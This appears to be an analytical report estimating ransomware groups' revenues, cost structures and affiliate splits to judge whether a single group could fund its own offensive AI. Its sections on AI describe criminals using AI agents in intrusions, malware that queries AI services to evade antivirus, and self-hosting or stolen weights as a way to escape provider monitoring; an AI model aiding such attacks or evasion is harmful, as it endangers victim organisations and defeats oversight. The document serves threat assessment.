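# Could ransomware profits pay for criminal groups' own offensive AI?

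## Ransomware groups, offensive AI and the question of money

Ransomware is malicious software that makes a victim's files unusable, normally by encrypting them, which means scrambling them so that only someone with a secret number, the key, can unscramble them. The attackers then sell the victim the key. In the early years criminals mostly locked single computers. They now target whole organisations, such as schools, hospitals, manufacturers and law firms, which can pay far more. ENISA (2026), the European Union's cybersecurity agency, judged in its *Threat Landscape 2026* that financially motivated attacks, and ransomware in particular, had the greatest short-term impact of the incidents it recorded. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that victims paid $820 million in 2025, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

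AI has become good at some of the work that goes into an attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, singled out finding flaws in software and writing malicious code. The companies that sell the strongest AI can watch for criminal customers and close their accounts, so a ransomware group that wanted AI nobody could take away would have to run or build its own. The question is whether any one group has the money to do that.

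### How a ransomware attack makes money

According to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* (2023), a white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, the ransomware business took shape in 2013, when the gang behind the GameOverZeus malware released CryptoLocker, which combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. The paper also describes how attacks usually unfold. Criminals first gain access to many networks at once, through stolen passwords or devices without security updates, and then pick out the organisations that look able to pay. They spread through the chosen network, delete whatever backups they can reach, encrypt the files and leave a demand.

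A company with good backups can restore its own files and ignore the demand. As more companies learned to do so, the groups began copying data before encrypting it and threatening to publish it. Many groups now keep a leak site on the dark web (the part of the internet reachable only through anonymising software), where they name victims and post the files of those who refuse to pay. Some have given up encryption and rely on the threat alone. The group Hunters International switched in mid-2025, under police scrutiny and with profits falling, and renamed itself World Leaks. According to the security company Darktrace's *When Reality Diverges from the Playbook*, its new set-up includes a chat portal for negotiations and a page where journalists can see stolen files 24 hours before the public. Darktrace nonetheless found encryption in one World Leaks attack, so the two crimes are not always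 separate in practice.

Victims who pay a ransomware group not to publish their data have to trust the group to keep its promise. When the National Crime Agency disrupted LockBit, then one of the largest ransomware groups, in 2024, it found that the group had never deleted the data of victims who paid, according to *Beyond the Hype* (2026), a commentary by Will Lyne and Jamie MacColl for RUSI, a London defence think tank.

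Ransoms move in cryptocurrency, digital cash that passes between accounts without a bank. Bitcoin accounted for 97% of the payments that US financial institutions reported for 2022 to 2024, according to *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), a report by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspicious transactions. The median payment in 2024 was about $155,000. Bitcoin records every transfer on a public ledger, so analysts who can tie an account to a ransomware group can add up what arrives in it. Ransoms identified this way are called on-chain payments. The group still has to turn the coins into money it can spend without being traced, and this step, the cash-out, costs it a further share of the ransom.

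Few gangs do all of this alone. Under ransomware-as-a-service (RaaS), the operator supplies the malware, the payment site and usually the leak site, and takes a cut of each ransom. The affiliate breaks in, steals the data and launches the malware, and usually keeps most of the money. Many affiliates buy access from an initial access broker, a criminal who breaks into networks and sells the entry, typically for thousands of dollars. Brokers receive little of the total. Chainalysis traced about $14 million in payments to them, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

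News coverage tends to treat these roles as one. After the attack on Royal Mail, the British postal service, the public blamed LockBit, the operator, which denied responsibility until it had worked out which of its affiliates was behind the attack. One person can also hold both roles. The Gentlemen, an operator that appeared around mid-2025, recruits affiliates on criminal forums and listed about 332 victims on its leak site in the first five months of 2026. *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen*, a report by security researchers at Check Point Research, identifies eight affiliate accounts in the malware samples they collected. One belongs to the administrator, who apparently carries out some of the attacks too.

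Lyne and MacColl attribute the modern ransomware business to this division of labour, cryptocurrency and the shift from targeting individuals to targeting organisations. They say the malware itself relied on many elements that criminals had used against banks for nearly a decade.

### What it takes to have an AI model

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to produce text, including computer code. Those patterns are stored in its weights, a long list of numbers that set how strongly each part of the model influences the others. Anyone with a copy of the weights and strong enough computers can run the model. An agent is a model with tools, so it can run commands, look at the results and decide on a next step with little human help.

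Training sets a model's weights. In the first and most expensive stage, a developer feeds the model up to trillions of examples. Bengio and colleagues estimate that this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic, running for weeks or months. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Further training adjusts a finished model. It takes much less computing power than training a new one, but a good deal of skilled labour. One method is fine-tuning, in which developers show the model examples from the field where it should improve, such as a large set of radiology images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards successful attempts. It suits work whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics or programming.

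Running a trained model also takes chips, and models that reason step by step before answering take more. Computing for both training and running models is measured in GPU-hours, each of which is one hour's use of one chip. Eight chips working for a day use 192 GPU-hours. Ten thousand chips working for thirty days, near the bottom of the range that Bengio and colleagues give for the first stage of training, use 7.2 million GPU-hours.

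The leading American AI companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access over the internet. Others, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Developers cannot recall these models, because deleting the files from a hosting website does not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

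### Offensive and independent

An offensive AI capability is AI that does part of an attack, which is a deliberately broad definition. It includes the uses of ChatGPT that members of the ransomware group Black Basta discussed in leaked chats, which were phishing (messages that trick people into giving something away) and checking stolen email addresses. It also includes a much more ambitious operation that Marius Baciu of the security company Bitdefender investigated. His *3AM Hits European Schools* (2026) describes an attack with the 3AM ransomware in which a human did some of the work and an AI agent did the rest. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) reports that ransomware affiliates approved the steps of AI workflows that they aimed at an estimated 62 organisations. A definition that required AI to carry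 out an attack with no human involved would exclude all of these cases.

A capability is independent if no AI company can monitor or withdraw it. A company that runs the model handles every request, so it can notice an attack in progress and tell the victim or the police what it knows. It can also cut off the attacker's access. Security researchers have found experimental malware that contacts an AI service while running and requests new code to evade antivirus software. Bengio and colleagues point out that such malware is easy to disrupt, because it stops working as intended once the provider suspends the attacker's account.

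A criminal group that runs its own model cannot lose it to an AI company's decision, but that model may well be weaker than one the group could rent. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models (those whose weights stay with the developer) were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. A group that rents can use something close to the state of the art until the provider catches it.

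### Four levels of capability

A group can get offensive AI in four ways, which differ in what the group has to pay for and who can stop it.

| Level | What the group does | What it pays for | Independent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting access | Uses someone else's AI service through a paid or stolen account | Subscriptions, usage fees or stolen logins | No |
| Self-hosting | Runs an open-weight model on computers it controls | Chips or GPU-hours, and someone to keep the system working | Yes |
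| Specialising | Trains an existing open-weight model further on attack tasks, then runs it | The costs of self-hosting, plus GPU-hours for training, skilled staff and suitable data | Yes |
| Training from scratch | Builds a new model without starting from anyone else's | Computing power, staff and data on a far larger scale | Yes |

Only self-hosting, specialising and training from scratch give a group independence. A group that downloads an open-weight model and runs it is self-hosting, but if it pays a company to run the same model, it is renting, and the company can read its requests and close its account. Some companies also let customers fine-tune a model through the company's own service. A group that did this would have a customised model but would still not be independent, because the weights would never leave the company.

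A thief who copied the weights of a closed model and ran them privately would be as independent as anyone hosting an open model, and would have a better model. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

The definition also leaves out cloud companies. A group that rents computers to run its open-weight model is beyond the AI companies' control, but the owner of those computers can still switch them off. The group would then lose the machines but keep the model, which it could move elsewhere. The definition therefore counts rented computers as under the group's control, and measures against self-hosting have to act on the supply of chips and GPU-hours.

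### One group's surplus against the cost

For each level, the question is whether one group's disposable surplus covers the cost. Disposable surplus is what a group has left to invest after paying affiliates, suppliers, staff, cash-out fees and its own members. The cost includes maintaining the capability as well as acquiring it, because a self-hosted model uses GPU-hours for as long as the group runs it.

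Whether ransomware could pay for a new AI model depends on what individual gangs earn, because rival gangs don't pool their money. FinCEN counted about $2.1 billion in ransom payments from 2022 to 2024, or roughly $700 million a year, which would buy two models a year if each cost $300 million. But that money went to 267 ransomware variants, which are roughly brands. LockBit, which took the second-largest amount, accounted for $252 million over the three years, or $84 million a year, and most of that went to affiliates. The NCSC and the National Crime Agency reported in 2023 that the operator's usual cut had been about 45% until shortly before, and was falling. Even at 45%, LockBit's operator would have received about $38 million a year and needed about eight years of that income to buy one model, with nothing left for wages, servers or the people in charge.

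FinCEN's totals include some attempted payments, but they cover only what US institutions reported, so LockBit's worldwide income was probably higher. Even with double the reported income, LockBit would still have needed four years to raise the money. LockBit was also an exceptional earner. The ten highest-earning variants took about $1.5 billion of the total, while Phobos, with 202 reported incidents, took $13 million in three years.

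A group that carries out its own attacks keeps more of each ransom. Conti, a large Russian-speaking gang, paid most of its attackers a salary and a commission, and the core group kept most of the profits. Around the start of 2022, its boss left with most of the money meant for wages. The National Crime Agency linked him to a cryptocurrency wallet holding about $95 million. The remaining members could not pay the people doing the work and told everyone to disband for a time. Conti had made a large sum that it could have invested, but one man held the money and did not spend it on the group.

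Groups with surplus money must also think AI is worth spending it on. Lyne and MacColl argue that criminals innovate when an existing source of income dries up and otherwise stick with what works, and they expect wide use of AI agents only if present methods become much less profitable. Reports from late 2026 suggest that use is spreading anyway. On 30 November, Marchive (2026) wrote in *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* that the number of ransomware brands whose affiliates attack with AI was still growing, with Rhysida the latest. But an affiliate can start with a rented account, which is a much smaller commitment than paying to own the AI.

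## How ransom revenue is counted, and what the counts show

Nobody has complete accounts for the ransomware business. Chainalysis used the Bitcoin ledger to estimate that ransomware groups received $820 million in 2025. The US government's figures come from bank reports and complaints to the FBI, and the FBI's total for 2025 is about 4% of Chainalysis's. The figures differ mostly because they count different things.

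### From a ransom note to a total

A Bitcoin address works like an account number, except anyone can create as many as they want without giving a name. The ledger might show that one address sent three bitcoins to another on a certain day, but not that the sender was a hospital and the recipient a criminal. Analysts therefore start from known ransom addresses, called seeds.

Seed addresses come from ransom notes, malware that researchers run on isolated computers, and leaks. Oosthoek, Cable and Smaragdakis (2022), in *A Tale of Two Markets*, took theirs from earlier studies and from Ransomwhere, a website where anyone can report a ransom address. They asked for evidence, such as a screenshot of the demand, and checked each report by hand. This gave them 7,321 addresses that had received about $101 million. One early operation, Locky, accounted for 7,037 of the addresses but only $8 million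 of the revenue, while the other 284 addresses had received $93 million.

Most ransomware-as-a-service groups create a new address for each victim, so a reported address usually reveals only one victim's payment. This also makes it hard to rank the groups. In the same dataset, NetWalker was the highest earner, ahead of Conti, but Oosthoek and colleagues warned that they had more complete data on NetWalker.

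Leaks can supply far more addresses. *Inside LockBit* (2025) examines a leaked database from that group containing nearly 60,000 Bitcoin addresses. Most victims who get a personal address never send anything to it, so the addresses can't be counted as payments.

The next step is to find other addresses with the same owner. The owner of an address must sign with that address's secret number to spend from it. If a single payment draws on addresses A and B, one person presumably holds both secrets. If another payment draws on B and C, analysts group A, B and C together. They call this multi-input clustering, and it lets them add up what the whole cluster received.

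Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero (2023), in *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations*, tested how well such methods work on 141 criminal groups. For 40% of the groups, clustering found no further addresses, probably because the criminals were avoiding it. Clustering can also add addresses that don't belong to the group. If a seed is an account at a cryptocurrency exchange, the exchange holds the secret number, so clustering can pull in thousands or even millions of its other customers' addresses. Analysts who don't screen out these accounts will count those customers' money as ransom.

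Some analysts also try to identify the address that received the change. A Bitcoin payment often spends more than the amount due, and the remainder goes back to the payer, frequently at a new address. The method affects the result even when the starting data are the same. In *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021), an improved way of identifying change addresses raised the measured flow from 15 dark-web markets to exchanges by 13.8%. But Gomez and colleagues found that the technique produced many false matches.

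Tracing can overcount, but starting from too few seed addresses is probably the bigger problem. Gomez and colleagues measured the resulting undercount in one case, the DeadBolt ransomware, which infected network storage devices. DeadBolt's operators released each victim's key on the Bitcoin ledger, so the researchers could find nearly every payment. The addresses they had collected by scanning the internet gave an estimate of $63,000 in revenue. The near-complete count was $2.47 million, 39 times as much.

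Multiplying Chainalysis's total by 39 would be a mistake, because DeadBolt took small sums from many owners of storage devices, few of whom would have told anyone. A company that pays a million dollars usually involves a negotiator, an exchange and often an insurer, so the payment leaves more records. But DeadBolt shows that a low figure for a poorly documented group is weak evidence that the group earned little.

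### Tying a payment to a group

Clustering shows which addresses belong together. Analysts then trace where a cluster's coins go to decide whether it belongs to a ransomware group, and which one. These groups often pool ransoms after receiving them, so if an unknown address sends its coins to a known ransomware address, analysts suspect that it received ransoms too.

*Showing the Receipts* (Cable, Gray and McCoy, 2024) also looked at where the money came from. Large victims tend to hire a negotiator, who buys the bitcoins and sends them. Criminals try to hide where a payment goes, but negotiators have less reason to hide where it came from. Earlier research on Conti's leaked chats had found that more than 70% of the Conti payments studied came from a single cluster of addresses. Cable and colleagues found that this cluster and a closely related one had also sent 41% of the ransomware-as-a-service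 payments in Ransomwhere.

They then checked every payment the two clusters had sent. They kept an address if it had received at least one bitcoin in no more than five payments and had then sent money to a known ransomware address. An indirect link to ransomware also counted if the address had split its money in the proportions that operators and affiliates usually use. This produced 541 payments worth $516 million, most of them new to the public record. A wider search from those addresses added $276 million, and the existing Ransomwhere data brought the total to $917 million.

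To check the result, they looked up all 1,013 addresses in the records of a second tracing company, whose data they had not used. Only eight had sent most of their money to places the company considered low-risk. Those eight held $3.6 million, or 0.4% of the total. This is good evidence that few of the payments were false matches, although the second company was reading the same ledger and had no list of confirmed ransoms either. The check does not measure how many payments both sources missed.

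The method also stopped producing new data in 2023, when payments from the two clusters ended soon after the Conti research came out. The negotiator may have changed its habits, or the trading desk it seems to have used may have closed for unrelated reasons.

An address's group label depends on where it sent the most money, and rebranding makes the labels less reliable. Cable and colleagues found heavy overlap in where Conti, Ryuk, Black Basta, Royal and Akira sent their money, which fits earlier reports that some of these groups grew out of others. A wrong label leaves the yearly total unchanged but can badly distort the figure for one group.

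Chainalysis has sources that academics don't, including police forces, banks and companies that help victims. Like its competitors, it doesn't publish its ransom addresses or the details of its method, partly because it may still be working with the police on the cases. Cable and colleagues list Chainalysis totals for 2019 to 2023 that add up to about $3.8 billion. Their own dataset, at $917 million, covers roughly a quarter of that, and outsiders can't check the rest.

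### Why the totals keep rising

The ledger is permanent, so an analyst who learns of a ransom address today can find a payment it received two years ago. Yearly totals therefore grow after publication. Chainalysis (2026), in *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, put on-chain payments for 2024 at $892 million, about 10% more than the $813 million estimated a year earlier. The same increase would raise the 2025 total from $820 million to about $900 million, and Chainalysis expects the total to approach or exceed that.

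The company described 2025 as an 8% decline, but it compared a new figure for 2025 with a 2024 figure that had had a year longer to grow. The first estimates were $813 million for 2024 and $820 million for 2025, a rise of just under 1%. The rise is about the same from the later 2024 figure of $892 million to the $900 million expected for 2025. Payments were flat in 2025, and the reported decline is probably an artefact of when the estimates were made.

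A 10% revision is fairly small. Chainalysis raised its 2022 total by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. It first put the 2020 total at $350 million and later raised it to $905 million. The revisions have shrunk since then, which suggests that the company now catches more payments early. Still, a 24% revision would put the 2025 total at just over $1 billion.

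All of these figures are dollar values at about the time of payment. A group that kept its bitcoins could end up with much more or much less.

### Bank reports and FBI complaints

FinCEN analysts searched reports from US financial institutions for ransomware, removed duplicates and added up the payments. The total was about $1.1 billion for 2023 and $734 million for 2024. The drop followed police operations against the ALPHV/BlackCat and LockBit groups. Chainalysis's figures fell by about a quarter in the same year.

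| Year | Chainalysis, first estimate | Chainalysis, later estimate | FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $350 million | $905 million | – |
| 2022 | about $457 million | $567 million | unclear |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | about $1.2 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 2024 | $813 million | $892 million | $734 million |
| 2025 | $820 million | – | – |

FinCEN's figures for 2022 are inconsistent. Its three-year total of $2.1 billion leaves less than $300 million for 2022. But it also reports a 77% increase from 2022 to 2023, which implies about $620 million for 2022 and a three-year total of about $2.5 billion. That would raise the average from $700 million a year to about $820 million. The difference changes little for any single group, but it is a reason not to rely on the second digit of FinCEN's figures.

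The two sources count different payments. FinCEN's figures come from US filings. They include attempted payments and a few reports about victims who never paid, and a single report can include legal transactions or repeat earlier activity, all of which raise the total. But late reports about 2024 are missing, because FinCEN stopped collecting reports for this analysis on 1 February 2025, a month after the period ended.

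Chainalysis aims to count ransom payments worldwide. If its figure and FinCEN's were both accurate, US filings would account for 82% of the world's ransom payments in 2024, which seems too high. Ransomware groups claimed 4,641 attacks in the first half of 2026, of which 1,989 (43%) were on American organisations, according to Bitdefender figures in inside-it.ch's *35 Schweizer Ransomware-Opfer im ersten Halbjahr* (2026). If the US share of payments were also 43%, FinCEN's $734 million would imply about $1.7 billion worldwide.

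This is a useful upper limit but a poor estimate. Ransomware groups regard American organisations as rich and able to raise cash quickly, so American victims probably account for a larger share of the money than of the attacks. US exchanges can also handle payments for foreign victims, and FinCEN's figures include attempted payments. Together, these factors could explain much of the gap, though some of it may well be money that Chainalysis has not found.

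The FBI's numbers are much lower. Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 3,611 ransomware complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center and $32.3 million in losses. For 2024, the center counted 3,156 complaints and just over $12 million in losses, according to Matishak's *FBI: Cyber fraud surges to $17.6 billion in losses*, a news story in The Record.

The FBI calls its loss figure artificially low. Some victims file a complaint without naming a sum, and the count excludes victims who report directly to an FBI field office. The total also normally leaves out lost business, wages and repairs. It averages about $9,000 per complaint, far below what any recent source gives as a typical ransom. The near-tripling since 2024 probably reflects a few more victims reporting a loss amount, because Chainalysis found flat payments over the same period. The FBI's figures are a reasonable guide to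 which ransomware brands are attacking Americans, but they are close to useless as a measure of criminal income.

### Why a typical ransom can be $60,000 or $769,000

The median is the middle payment when all payments are sorted by size. Recent medians differ by more than a factor of ten because each source includes different payments.

The median ransom payment depends heavily on which payments are counted, as two datasets that both draw on Ransomwhere show. Oosthoek and colleagues included early ransomware that locked single computers and demanded small ransoms, and their median payment was $1,176. Cable and colleagues counted only ransomware-as-a-service payments, and for much of their data only those of at least one bitcoin. Their median was $254,000.

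Chainalysis's median ransom payment for 2025 was $59,556, based on every ransom the company can trace, presumably including small ones from victims who never hired a negotiator. FinCEN's median for 2024 was $155,257, based on transactions that a financial institution found suspicious enough to report. Coveware, which helps organisations respond to attacks, uses only its own cases. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) gives a median of $400,000 for the third quarter of 2026.

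The highest figure, a median of $769,000, comes from the security company Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026). Sophos surveyed 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations that had suffered an attack in the past year. All had between 100 and 5,000 employees, so the survey left out the small firms that pay small ransoms. Sophos also removed ransoms of $40 million or more, but this made little difference because a few extreme values barely change a median.

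| Source | Whose payments | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Any victim whose payment the company traced | $59,556 |
| FinCEN, 2024 | Transactions that financial institutions reported | $155,257 |
| Coveware, third quarter of 2026 | Coveware's own cases | $400,000 |
| Sophos, 2026 survey | Organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees | $769,000 |

Medians also fluctuate. Coveware's median payment rose 167% in a single quarter while its average fell 45%, to about $1.03 million. Chainalysis's median rose from $12,738 in 2024. In an interview that MEXC reposted, Jacqueline Koven, Chainalysis's head of cyber threat intelligence, attributed that increase to a small number of unusually large payments. This would explain a rising average, but it is a poor explanation for a rising median. For the median to rise that much, many more victims must have paid mid-sized sums, or small payments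 must have become rarer or harder to trace.

The median payment is the wrong number for estimating what a group can afford, because a minority of very large ransoms brings in most of the money. FinCEN counted 1,476 incidents in 2024. Multiplying that count by the median gives $229 million, less than a third of the $734 million reported.

### Money that never shows up

Some victims pay and tell nobody. Coveware described leaked internal chats from the Silent Ransom Group, which steals data and mostly doesn't encrypt it, that identified several victims who had paid to keep the theft out of public view. A secret Bitcoin payment still appears on the ledger, but analysts won't recognise it as a ransom unless the money later passes through an address they know.

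Commercial tracing companies seem to miss many ransom payments. When Cable and colleagues checked their addresses with one such company, it had labelled all of the money from 51% of them as going to ransomware. For another 43%, it could link only some of the money to ransomware or other crime. The researchers took this as a sign that they had found ransoms the company didn't know about. How much money those ransoms represent is unknown, since a partial label might also mean that the company had lost track of the money.

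Other ransoms are paid in Monero, a cryptocurrency that hides the sender, the recipient and the amount, so the methods above don't work on them. FinCEN found 55 Monero payments worth $25.8 million over three years, compared with about $2 billion in Bitcoin. The true share could be higher, because FinCEN learns of a Monero payment only if an institution reports it. But criminals have a practical reason to keep asking for Bitcoin. Koven said in the same interview that they find it liquid and easy to use, even though anyone can trace it. Victims may also have only a few days to find half a million dollars, so they need a currency that is easy to buy in bulk.

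A group can also make money from a victim who refuses to pay, by selling the stolen files. Most raw files are hard to sell, because a buyer who wants the financial records has to find them among terabytes of useless data. On 25 March 2026 a user called Snow advertised a service on a Russian-speaking forum, promising to sort stolen data with software and human analysts and sell it by category, such as financial results, research or personal data. Harper (2026), writing for the security company Flare in *Leak Bazaar*, examined the offer. The thief would keep 70% and the platform 30%. A buyer could pay full price to have the data taken off the market, or half price for a copy that others could buy too.

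Under those terms, a thief needs three buyers at half price to earn more than from one exclusive sale. If that worked at scale, groups would have income that doesn't depend on victims paying, and those payments wouldn't look like ransoms on the ledger.

There is little sign that it worked. WatchGuard's *Leak Bazaar* lists nine victims and asking prices between $7,000 and $100,000. If all nine had sold once at the top price, the total would have been $900,000, about a tenth of one percent of a year's ransoms. The *Leakbazaar* page on Ransomware.live, which tracks leak sites, has recorded no activity since 10 May. Groups can also sell data privately, and nobody has a good count of those sales, but a specialist market that folded within two months is weak evidence of a large hidden income.

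### 2026, and a range to work with

Chainalysis published its total for 2025 in February 2026, so a comparable figure for 2026 is probably a couple of months away. The number of attacks has gone up: Bitdefender counted 4,641 claimed attacks in the first half of 2026, 6% more than the 4,381 a year earlier. The threat intelligence company KELA (2026) counted 3,349 claimed victims up to 13 May, about 14.5% more than in the same period of 2025. Connolly (2026) reported in *The State of Ransomware in Q3 2026*, written for the security company Emsisoft, that activity had reached new highs.

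These are the criminals' own claims, and criminals exaggerate. Arete, another company that responds to attacks, told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites. Even accurate claims are a poor guide to income. Claimed victims rose by 50% in 2025, but payments stayed flat because a smaller share of victims paid. Coveware's third-quarter figures show payment rates still close to their historic lows. The best guess for 2026 is therefore that payments will again total around $900 million, though a large move in either direction would not be very surprising.

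A defensible estimate for 2025 is $800 million to $1.2 billion. The low end is slightly below what Chainalysis has already traced, to allow for some false matches. The high end is the $1 billion that a revision like the one for 2022 would produce, plus nearly a fifth for ransoms that nobody ever identifies. That addition is a judgement, and the comparison with FinCEN leaves room for a larger one. On present evidence, Monero and data sales would add little, so a much larger total would have to come mostly from victims who paid in Bitcoin and kept quiet.

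## What one group earns and how much it can invest

A few ransomware groups collect most of the industry's income, and each can invest only what is left of its own share after paying its affiliates, running costs and leaders.

### A few groups take most of the money

About $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion that FinCEN counted for 2022 to 2024 went to ten ransomware brands. ALPHV/BlackCat alone took nearly a fifth of the total. These were the biggest earners among the brands that US financial institutions reported most often:

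| Brand | Ransoms, 2022–2024 | Incidents | Average per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALPHV/BlackCat | $395.3 million | 353 | $1.1 million |
| LockBit | $252.4 million | 353 | $715,000 |
| Black Basta | $137.7 million | 171 | $805,000 |
| Akira | $120.9 million | 376 | $322,000 |
| Hive | $96.3 million | 77 | $1.25 million |
| BlackSuit | $73.2 million | 81 | $904,000 |
| Royal | $69.8 million | 117 | $597,000 |

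These seven brands took about $1.15 billion in total, so the other three in the top ten took roughly $350 million. None of those three had more than 77 incidents, because a brand with more would have been among the ten most reported. They must have averaged at least about $1.5 million per incident, and more if they had fewer incidents. Clop may be one of them, since it has extorted more than $500 million since 2021, according to SC Media.

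The remaining 257 brands took in about $600 million over three years. That averages $2.3 million each, or less than $800,000 a year, before affiliates took their share.

Some of the brands belong to the same people. Royal renamed itself BlackSuit and took $143 million under the two names, more than Black Basta took. Analyst1's *Inside BlackBasta* (2025), which draws on about 200,000 leaked chat messages, traces Royal to a team inside Conti. Black Basta's core members also came from Conti, so former Conti people ran brands that took $281 million in three years, more than LockBit took. The brands operated as separate businesses, though a Black Basta negotiator known as tinker also worked for BlackSuit in 2024.

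Prosecutors and police have also published totals for a few groups, which include victims outside the United States. LockBit extracted at least $500 million from September 2019 to May 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian National with Developing and Operating LockBit Ransomware*. Akira had taken in about $244 million by late September 2025, according to *#StopRansomware* (2024), an advisory which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners updated in November 2025. An earlier CISA notice put Akira's total at $42 million, based on information up to February 2024. The difference is $202 million in about 19 months, or roughly $125 million a year. Some of that increase may be older payments that investigators found late.

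ICE (2025), the US immigration and customs agency, which also investigates cybercrime, reported that Royal and BlackSuit had received more than $370 million since 2022, over two and a half times FinCEN's $143 million. But ICE valued the coins at August 2025 prices, when a bitcoin was worth several times as much as in 2022 and 2023. The group would have had $370 million only if it had kept every coin, which no group with staff to pay can do.

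Scattered Spider, a loose network of mostly young English speakers, has taken at least $115 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United Kingdom National Charged in Connection with Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The money came from about 120 intrusions between May 2022 and September 2025, an average of close to $1 million per intrusion and $35 million a year. The department's *Alleged Member of Criminal Cyber Hacking Group “Scattered Spider” Arrested in Finland*, from July 2026, gives a rounder figure of more than $100 million. Both figures are allegations from criminal complaints, and the LockBit figure is an allegation from an indictment.

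A top group therefore takes in roughly $100 million to $130 million a year. BlackCat averaged $132 million a year over the three years FinCEN covered. If it received nearly all of its money before the police operation of December 2023, it averaged closer to $200 million a year until then.

Black Basta's chats help explain why the totals aren't higher. According to Analyst1, the group usually opened with a demand of 1 to 3% of the victim's annual revenue, then offered discounts. A Canadian property company with revenue of about $103 million agreed to pay $400,000, or 0.4%. Tinker, who read victims' stolen financial records to see what they could afford, thought this was the company's limit, but the group's leader, gg, wanted to push for $500,000. Tinker had also noticed that victims got payments approved much more easily if they were just under $1 million.

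### How a ransom gets divided

The Bitcoin ledger shows how some ransoms were split. *Money Over Morals* (Gray, Cable and colleagues, 2023) examined 32 addresses where Conti had received ransoms. From 17 of them, the money went immediately to two wallets in exact proportions. One address received 22 bitcoins, of which 25% went to one wallet and 75% to the other. The researchers took the smaller part to be the operator's. On that reading, the operator's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20% (nine cases). For Ryuk, the ransomware the same people ran before Conti, the most common share was 35%.

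LockBit's administrator typically took 20% of each ransom, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Some newer services take less to compete for affiliates. The Gentlemen takes 10%, an offer that Check Point Research calls aggressive, and the affiliates who work on an attack together often divide the other 90%. A sensible range for an operator's share today is 10% to 20%, though 10% is nearer the bottom of the market than the middle.

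On FinCEN's figures, a 20% share of BlackCat's ransoms would have been $79 million over three years, or $26 million a year. A 10% share would have been about $40 million, or $13 million a year. LockBit's operator would have received about $17 million a year at 20%. The indictment alleges that LockBit's administrator personally received at least $100 million in a little under five years, or about $21 million a year.

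The average group earns far less. Chainalysis's *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* cites counts of up to 85 active extortion groups in 2025. Split evenly, $820 million comes to $9.6 million per group, of which the operator keeps between $1 million and $1.9 million before costs.

Most groups earn even less than that. If the ten biggest groups again took 70% of the money, the other 75 averaged $3.3 million, and their operators had between $330,000 and $660,000 a year. Chainalysis thinks the market has become less concentrated since the big groups broke up, so the true figure for a typical operator is probably between the two estimates.

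A gang that does its own break-ins can keep much more. The other 15 Conti addresses showed no split, which fits a business that paid many of its attackers wages. Black Basta kept the same arrangement, paying some people wages and others commission. Flare's *Deciphering Black Basta’s Infrastructure from the Chat Leak* distinguishes the employees, who worked in offices under the leader's strict supervision, from more independent operatives.

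### What it costs to run a group

The best accounts of a ransomware business come from Conti, whose internal chats a Ukrainian researcher leaked in February 2022. Gray and colleagues found 666 Bitcoin addresses in the messages and read the conversation around each one to work out what it was for. Addresses for salaries had received $21.9 million, addresses for reimbursing expenses $3.8 million, and addresses used for both $5.4 million. The total was $31.2 million in about 20 months, or roughly $19 million a year.

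Conti paid its ordinary staff little. A manager who called himself mango sent Conti's boss a monthly budget of $146,294 for 81 people, or about $1,800 each. Sixteen of them were reverse engineers, who take software apart to find out how it works, and they averaged less than $1,500 a month. Conti recruited on ordinary Russian job sites, and some of the people it hired didn't know what the company did.

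That budget comes to about $1.8 million a year, far less than the salary addresses received. Mango's people were only part of Conti, and the salary addresses probably also received what senior members took for themselves. The researchers could tie $1.2 million to one manager, tramp, and $470,000 to mango, but they warn that these sums are incomplete.

Researchers traced $77.9 million in ransoms to Conti. A 20% share of that would be about $16 million, half of what Conti spent, so the group clearly had more income. Chainalysis put Conti's ransoms at $180 million for 2021 alone, and the addresses without a split suggest that the group kept the full amount of some ransoms.

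Tramp went on to lead Black Basta under the name gg. Trellix's *Analysis of Black Basta Ransomware Chat Leaks* describes two Moscow offices, with drivers and a canteen. Food for the two offices cost about $2,000 a week. Protection may have been a larger expense. According to Analyst1, gg wrote that he had long been paying officers of the FSB and the GRU, two Russian intelligence services, though he gave no amount. Armenian police arrested him in June 2024, and he was back in Moscow two days later. He suspected that somebody had informed on him for the US government's $10 million reward, which is more than an average group collects in a year.

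Buying access costs little. Initial access brokers received at least $14 million in 2025, according to Chainalysis, up from about $1 million in 2020, according to Chapman in *Stay Ahead of Ransomware*. The 2025 total is less than 2% of the ransoms, and some of it came from other brokers or from criminals with no interest in ransomware. The average price of access to one victim fell from $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026. Darkweb IQ, which collected the prices, attributes the drop to a glut of cheap access that is hard to use. Deep access to a large company still sells at a premium.

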